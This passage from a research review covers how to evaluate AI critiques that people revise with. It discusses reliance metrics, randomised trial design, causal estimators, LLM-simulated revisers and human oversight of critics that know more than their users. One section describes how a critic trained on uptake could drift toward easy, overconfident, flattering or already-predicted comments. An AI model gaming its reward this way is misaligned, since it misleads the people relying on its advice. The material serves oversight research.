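A low score on relative AI reliance indicates under-use, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates over-trust. The AI gave sound advice on two faults in Ana's letter, the misspelling and the missing evidence. She fixed one of them, so her relative AI reliance was 50%. The closing time she gave was right, but she followed the AI's wrong advice about it, so her relative self-reliance was 0%. Her uptake rate of 67% looks better than either score.

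*Think Before You Accept* did not record whether each part of the draft was originally correct, but its acceptance rates are close to these measures. With reasons, students accepted more of the sound suggestions and rejected more of the flawed ones, but the fall in uptake does not show either improvement.

Uptake rate and quality gain should be kept separate because they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways for an AI to explain its advice. Explanations with examples increased relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9%, compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the advice. But they reduced relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6%, compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the size of either effect is very uncertain. Both effects involve people following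 the AI more often, so both would look like successes if judged by uptake rate alone.

Combining the measures into one score doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can raise that score just by following advice more often if the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

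These measures are harder to apply to revision than to decisions with a right answer. Ben's code for average ratings and the AI's suggested fix were both wrong, so his case counts towards neither measure. Yet the AI was right about the crash, and the best response was to write a different fix. To include such cases, researchers would have to judge the AI's diagnosis and its suggested fix separately.

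The measures also need experts to decide which suggestions are sound, so they lose much of uptake's cost advantage. A reasonable compromise is to have experts check a random sample of adopted and rejected suggestions, then use the results to estimate the two adoption rates in the formula. A company or university could then keep counting uptake daily and repeat the expert check whenever the model or its users changed.

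### Training a critic to be followed

An imperfect measure can do more damage as a training target than as a statistic. Suppose developers reward a critic whenever a matching change follows one of its comments. From Ana's revisions, the critic would learn to make more comments like the one about the spelling and the one about the closing time, which Ana believed even though it was false. It would learn to make fewer like the one about the survey, its most valuable suggestion, because acting on it took an hour.

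No researchers in the nine cases trained a critic on people's uptake and then tested it for such a drift, so the evidence is indirect. The closest case is Atlassian's filter, which learned from whether developers had resolved earlier comments, but the company's figures don't show whether it removed good advice about design.

Such training might also remove suggestions about testing and effects on the wider system. On GitHub, developers adopted only 7.6% and 6.5% of these AI suggestions, respectively, compared with about 17% of those for improving code or fixing defects. A critic could more than double its expected reward by replacing a suggestion about tests with one about tidier code. Dropping the suggestions about testing would be right if they were worse, but adoption rates alone don't show whether advice was bad or would just take a long time to follow.

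Some useful comments ask about the code instead of suggesting a change. Questions and other attempts to understand the code made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code. One reviewer asked why the author was removing a login component from a test. The answer to such a question may show that the change was a mistake, or that it was fine. Rewarding a critic only for adopted suggestions does little to encourage these questions.

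The ICLR trial suggests the opposite. Thakkar and colleagues sorted the AI's feedback into five topics, and reviewers used between 14% and 18% of the items on each, with no statistically significant differences. Comments on figures and formatting had the lowest rate, and comments on theory and proofs had one of the highest. Training a critic on these reviewers' choices would therefore not have rewarded a shift toward formatting. However, to act on the feedback about theory, reviewers only had to clarify a point they had already made, which is much easier than repairing a proof.

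A critic could also raise its uptake rate without finding easier faults. ICLR reviewers used a larger share of the feedback when they received fewer items, so a critic might learn to mention only its safest point. It might learn to sound certain, too. Wu and Schunn suggest that writers may ignore a comment containing "maybe" or "possibly" because the hedge makes the commenter seem less competent. If so, the training would discourage a critic from expressing doubt, even though doubt should prompt a reviser to check the comment.

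There is weaker evidence that training on uptake would reward flattery. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, people added more text after feedback from an accurate AI than from a mildly flattering one. Praise also gives people nothing to change. Training on ratings of how helpful a comment felt would probably encourage flattery more than training on uptake would.

A critic can also be agreeable by recommending what the reviser was about to do anyway. Italian translators who saw the human highlights would have made about half of their changes without them. A critic rewarded when revisers make the changes it recommends gets full credit for predicting such edits, although it contributes nothing to the result. Developers could remove this incentive by subtracting the rate at which similar people make the same change without the comment, but they would still be rewarding changes that make the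 work worse.

Lu and colleagues propose training a model on the edits that TAs made to the AI's draft comments. These edits are more informative than a click to accept or reject because they show what a subject expert wanted changed. But they also reflected what TAs thought students would put up with. Because busy students skip long comments, TAs shortened them, often by cutting the explanation of why a missing point mattered. TAs also sometimes gave a more direct hint when students seemed stuck. A model trained on these edits might write comments that students follow more readily but learn less from.

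## How to test critiques when people do the revising

None of the nine cases combines a count of the comments people followed, a blind grade for the finished work, and a later test of the reviser's own skill. One randomised trial could include all three.

### A trial with four groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI model's comments help students write letters like Ana's. Every student submits a draft. A computer then assigns each student at random to revise it in one of four ways:

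- with no critique, only an instruction to revise
- with a generic checklist, including questions such as "Does every claim have evidence?"
- with a teacher's comments on the student's own draft
- with the AI model's comments on the student's own draft

The quality gain is the difference between the AI group and the group with no critique. Comparing the AI group with the checklist group shows how much more comments on a student's own draft help than a general reminder does. Comparing the AI group with the teacher group matters to a school that could pay for either kind of critique.

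Each person's first draft should be final before anyone knows which kind of feedback that person will get. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot in which 50 students review scientific manuscripts. The organisers will lock each student's initial review, then reveal whether the student gets human or AI feedback. They will also log any outside use of AI, because students given human feedback might consult another AI on their own, and their revisions would then not show how people revise without AI.

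The model should also comment on the drafts in the other three groups, but no student should see those comments. Researchers can then measure how often students make the suggested changes unprompted.

To measure over-trust, the researchers give an extra group of students AI comments, one in ten of which is deliberately flawed. Experts confirm beforehand that following the flawed comments would make the letter worse. The researchers exclude this group from the main comparison because the planted flaws would make the AI look worse than it is. With 200 students in the group, the share who follow the bad advice has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

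The students need some warning that a critique can be wrong, but not so much that they start looking for planted flaws. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos with help from AI scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The researchers told the experts in the instructions that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but not that anyone had planted errors. After a trial with students, the researchers should also point out the planted flaws so that no one continues to believe them.

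Two graders then score each whole letter without knowing which group it came from or whether it is a draft or a revision. Scoring the whole letter captures the harm from flawed changes and from sound changes that clash with each other. The graders should also assess aspects of the letter that the AI was not told to comment on.

Software records how long each student spends reading comments and revising. The main comparison should not adjust for this time, because a critique may work partly by leading people to spend longer revising. But a gain of two points with five extra minutes of work is a different result from the same gain with an extra hour.

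A few weeks later, everyone improves the same flawed letter without help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) uses a similar test. After 30 minutes of data analysis with AI, participants improve a plan and evaluate an analysis without it. They all start from the same material, so differences in their edits can't come from differences in their drafts. Because that test comes right after the AI-assisted work, a delay is needed to show whether any skill lasts.

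| Step | Weakness it repairs |
|---|---|
| Random assignment after the draft | Different students used each RiPPLE workflow, in different semesters |
| A group with no critique | Beko could compare only the months before and after its tool arrived |
| A checklist group | The Hong Kong trial could not separate the advice from the encouragement to keep working |
| A teacher group | The German trial could not show whether AI comments beat the help a school already offers |
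| Unseen AI comments | The ICLR trial could not tell which matching edits the feedback had caused |
| Planted flaws | Nobody knew how many of the ignored comments on RiPPLE or GitHub were sound |
| Blind human graders | At Michigan, the same AI pipeline judged drafts for the feedback and scored the revisions |
| A record of time | Students who gave reasons in *Think Before You Accept* also took longer, but no group spent that time on another task |
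| A later test of skill | Michigan's two quizzes differed in difficulty, which blurred the comparison |

### Why everyone assigned should count

The main result should be the intention-to-treat comparison, which compares everyone in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they revised. More motivated writers are more likely to revise, so even if the comments did nothing, those who revised might average 75 points and the rest 65. Comparing those two averages would make a useless critique look valuable.

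Excluding everyone who didn't revise from both groups can make a helpful critique look harmful. Suppose 30 of 100 students revise without any critique and average 80 points. In the AI group, 30 similar students revise and also average 80, but the comments lead 20 weaker writers to revise too, which raises their average from 66 to 70. The revisers in the AI group now average 76, four points below the revisers who got no critique, even though the critique helped 20 students and harmed none.

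### Dividing by the difference in revision rates

A teacher may still want to know how much the critique helped the students who revised because of it. Economists and statisticians often estimate this kind of effect with the Wald estimator, which *Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects in Completely Randomized Experiments* (2023) defines as one difference divided by another:

**Effect on prompted revisers = difference in average score ÷ difference in the share who revised**

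If students given an AI critique score 3 points higher on average than students given none, and 60% of them revise compared with 40%, the estimate is 3 ÷ 0.20, or 15 points. Dividing by 0.20 assumes that the whole difference comes from the 20% of students who revised only because of the critique.

This holds only if the critique makes no difference to anyone else. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this condition, the exclusion restriction, a strong one that researchers have to defend case by case. For critiques it will often be false, because the 40% who would have revised anyway now have comments in front of them and probably revise differently.

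If revising alone adds nothing but the comments add five points for anyone who revises, the 60% of the AI group who revise gain five points each, which raises the group's average by three. The estimator still gives 15 points, three times the true effect, because it counts the gains of students who would have revised anyway as gains of the students who revised because of the critique.

Marshall (2016) shows in *Coarsening Bias* that this kind of error can arise whenever researchers record a treatment with several intensities as only yes or no. Recording how much each student revised would help somewhat, but not if the comments led students who habitually revise to make better changes of the same length.

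In the ICLR trial, feedback added 14 words to the average review and raised the update rate by about 14.5 percentage points, so the estimator gives about 97 extra words per prompted update. If the feedback also led each habitual reviser to add 20 more words than usual, the true figure for prompted updates is about 84.

The estimator also assumes that the critique does not stop anyone from revising. Praise could stop a student from revising by convincing them that the draft is finished.

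A better version counts who opened the critique instead of who revised. Students in the group with no critique can't open one, so no habitual openers distort the result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this one-sided case, in which the divisor is the share of the assigned group that took up the offer. In the earlier example, 40% of students opened the critique and the average gain was two points, so dividing two by 0.4 gives the true gain of five points for those who opened it.

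Even this version fails if the offer affects people who never open the comments, perhaps because the notification reminds them to reread their letter. When few people take up an offer, small effects on the rest bias the estimate a lot. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulates a case in which only 15% of people take up a treatment and the other 85% gain 0.20 standard deviations just from being offered it. That gain alone adds about 1.1 standard deviations to the estimated effect on the 15%. The estimate is therefore best reported as a secondary result, next to the comparison of everyone assigned.

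### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect they care about, which is called 80% power. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the approximate number is:

**People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d²**

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares d, halving the effect size quadruples the required sample size.

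| Effect to detect (d) | People per group | Where an effect of this size might matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 25 | The smallest effect that the 50-student pilot could reliably detect |
| 0.50 | 63 | A large benefit from reading the comments |
| 0.19 | 435 | The gain in the German trial |
| 0.13 | 929 | The German trial's difference on a new essay |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | A slight advantage of AI comments over a teacher's |

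Four groups of 435 make 1,740 students, not counting those who get planted flaws. A trial of that size could detect a gain like the one in Germany, but probably not a small difference between the AI and the teacher or a small lasting improvement in skill.

Low take-up can greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. If comments help the students who read them by d = 0.50 but only 38% read them, the average effect on everyone assigned is 0.19, and the trial needs 435 people per group instead of 63. The World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the general rule that the required sample grows with the inverse square of take-up, so a trial with 25% take-up needs 16 times as many people as one with full take-up. The rule changes if the effect differs between people, as a later World Bank post discusses. For example, if the students who read comments are those with most to gain, persuading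 the rest to read will raise the average effect by less than the rule implies.

Assigning whole classes also requires more participants. The research organisation J-PAL explains that people in the same group tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less new information. With classes of 32 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the required number rises from 435 to about 1,780. Assigning individual students within each class avoids most of this increase, although classmates may then share their comments.

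Scoring the drafts as well as the revisions reduces the sample the trial needs. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the draft score cuts the required sample from 435 to about 222.

### Language models as stand-ins for revisers

Recruiting 1,740 students would be slow and expensive, so researchers may want to use models as revisers instead. *Closing the Loop*, a 2024 study by Nair, Tan and colleagues, compared simulated students with real ones. The real students had written economics essays and revised them after receiving three reviews from classmates. The researchers trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on 291 of these revisions.

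GPT-4, acting as the grader, gave the real students' revisions higher scores than the simulated ones. For ten essays, a person also counted how many changes followed the feedback and how many went beyond it:

| Reviser | Changes that followed the feedback | Changes that went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (range across settings) | 1.6–1.9 | 0.5–2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (range across settings) | 1.1–3.6 | 1.3–4.1 |

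These figures are rough because they come from ten essays and one annotator, but the real students followed more of the advice than either model did at any setting. Training a critic on simulated revisions can also tailor its comments to the way the simulator revises. When the simulated student made only minimal edits, training pushed the critic towards comments on particular words, sentences and paragraphs, which suit a reviser who changes little. Nair and colleagues strongly advise against using their simulations in place of real students.

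Being more capable does not make newer models revise like people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three newer models. The students made small changes that shifted their essays in varied directions, while the models made larger changes that shifted all the essays in a similar direction and reduced pronouns by 40% to 60%.

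The models also changed claims when asked only to correct grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. If a model rewrites this much on its own, a better score may have little to do with the critique. However, Abdulhai and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate a student, so a simulator built to do that might do better.

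A problem with imitation is that the model can usually produce the right answer already. In Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, seven models played students who had made a mistake in maths and then received feedback. On arithmetic problems, the largest model corrected its answer 96% of the time when the feedback addressed the misconception behind the mistake, 94% when it addressed a different misconception, and 93% when the model was told only that the answer was wrong.

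A test with this simulated student would find almost no difference between an excellent critique and an irrelevant one. More capable models were generally less selective. Training made two smaller models far more selective, with a gap of more than 50 percentage points in the best case. Do and colleagues did not give the same feedback to real students, so it is unclear how selective a realistic simulator should be.

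Simulated people are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and more positive in their feedback. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic simulators. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT-based simulator adjusted its objections far less than real users did when an assistant challenged their opinion. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came closer to real users, so realism depends heavily on the choice of model.

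In ordinary revision too, a critic could look excellent or useless depending on which model revises. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at programming problems. On one benchmark, the best and worst of four models differed by 10.8 percentage points when each attempt was independent, and by 51.7 points when the models received details of the failed tests after each attempt. On some tasks, models resubmitted the same answer or broke something that had worked.

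Model revisers are still worth using before a human trial because they can expose comments that are impossible to act on, test the software and help researchers discard the weakest critics at little cost. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that controlled studies with real students under matched guidance could show how closely simulated behaviour tracks theirs. The four-group trial could make this comparison by also having models revise the same drafts with the same comments. If the comments that help the models most also help the students most, later trials could use models for more of the early screening.

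### When the critic knows more than the reviser

Ana can reject a false closing time because she knows the library. AI oversight may depend on people who lack such knowledge, like a junior programmer revising encryption code on the advice of a model that is far better at encryption. The programmer might improve the code just by accepting every suggestion. The trial therefore also needs a comparison in which software applies every AI suggestion without human involvement. If people's revisions are no better than the software's, their judgment did not improve the result.

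Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Confirmation bias*, using questions instead of revisions. Their 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, before and after talking to an AI model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Talking to it raised their accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

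Seeing the model's arguments for both possible answers improved people's accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people got the answer right despite the model's initial mistake, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Non-experts can therefore catch some errors by questioning an AI. But in a second experiment, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

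Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful study, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the participants probably knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a trial with today's critics may overstate how well people will supervise later models.

A second AI that argues against the first might help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and claims about obscure scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

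The result is encouraging but not strong. Each condition had only about 100 people, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started lower. Weaker AI models did not benefit consistently from the same debates, which is another reason not to use models in place of people. A revision trial could test debate by attaching another model's objection to each comment.

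In another set of human experiments, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) found that people were less accurate than an AI when answering questions but more accurate than it when critiquing answers. On one set of maths questions, their accuracy was 53% when critiquing, compared with 46% for the AI's original answers. But the AI was a small model, and none of these experiments had people revise work.

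Researchers can plant errors in the critiques to test whether a warning, a request for reasons or an opposing critic helps non-experts reject bad advice. The errors could range from some that a careful reader can spot, to some that require a search, to some that only a specialist would recognise. People who miss errors they could have caught by rereading their own draft are unlikely to catch the harder ones. If people catch the easy errors, a good average could hide the most important problem, which is that they accept nearly all the specialist ones.

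Planted errors can't show how often the critic makes mistakes on its own, because the researchers decide how many to plant. They also cover only mistakes that somebody can recognise. *EduPanel* excluded errors that raters could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair but left out the kind of error that matters most for oversight.

A planted error may also be less convincing than a real one. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model might not argue effectively for a wrong answer on request, particularly if its training rewarded truthful answers. Researchers could instead show revisers mistakes that experts have found in the critic's past feedback. These errors would be more realistic, but they wouldn't include any that the experts missed.

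Blind grading also becomes unreliable when the critic's knowledge exceeds that of every available expert, because the graders may accept the same false claims as the reviser. Researchers would then have to judge the revision by its consequences, such as whether attackers can break a revised encryption scheme or whether an experiment produces the predicted result. Those consequences take years to appear for some kinds of work.
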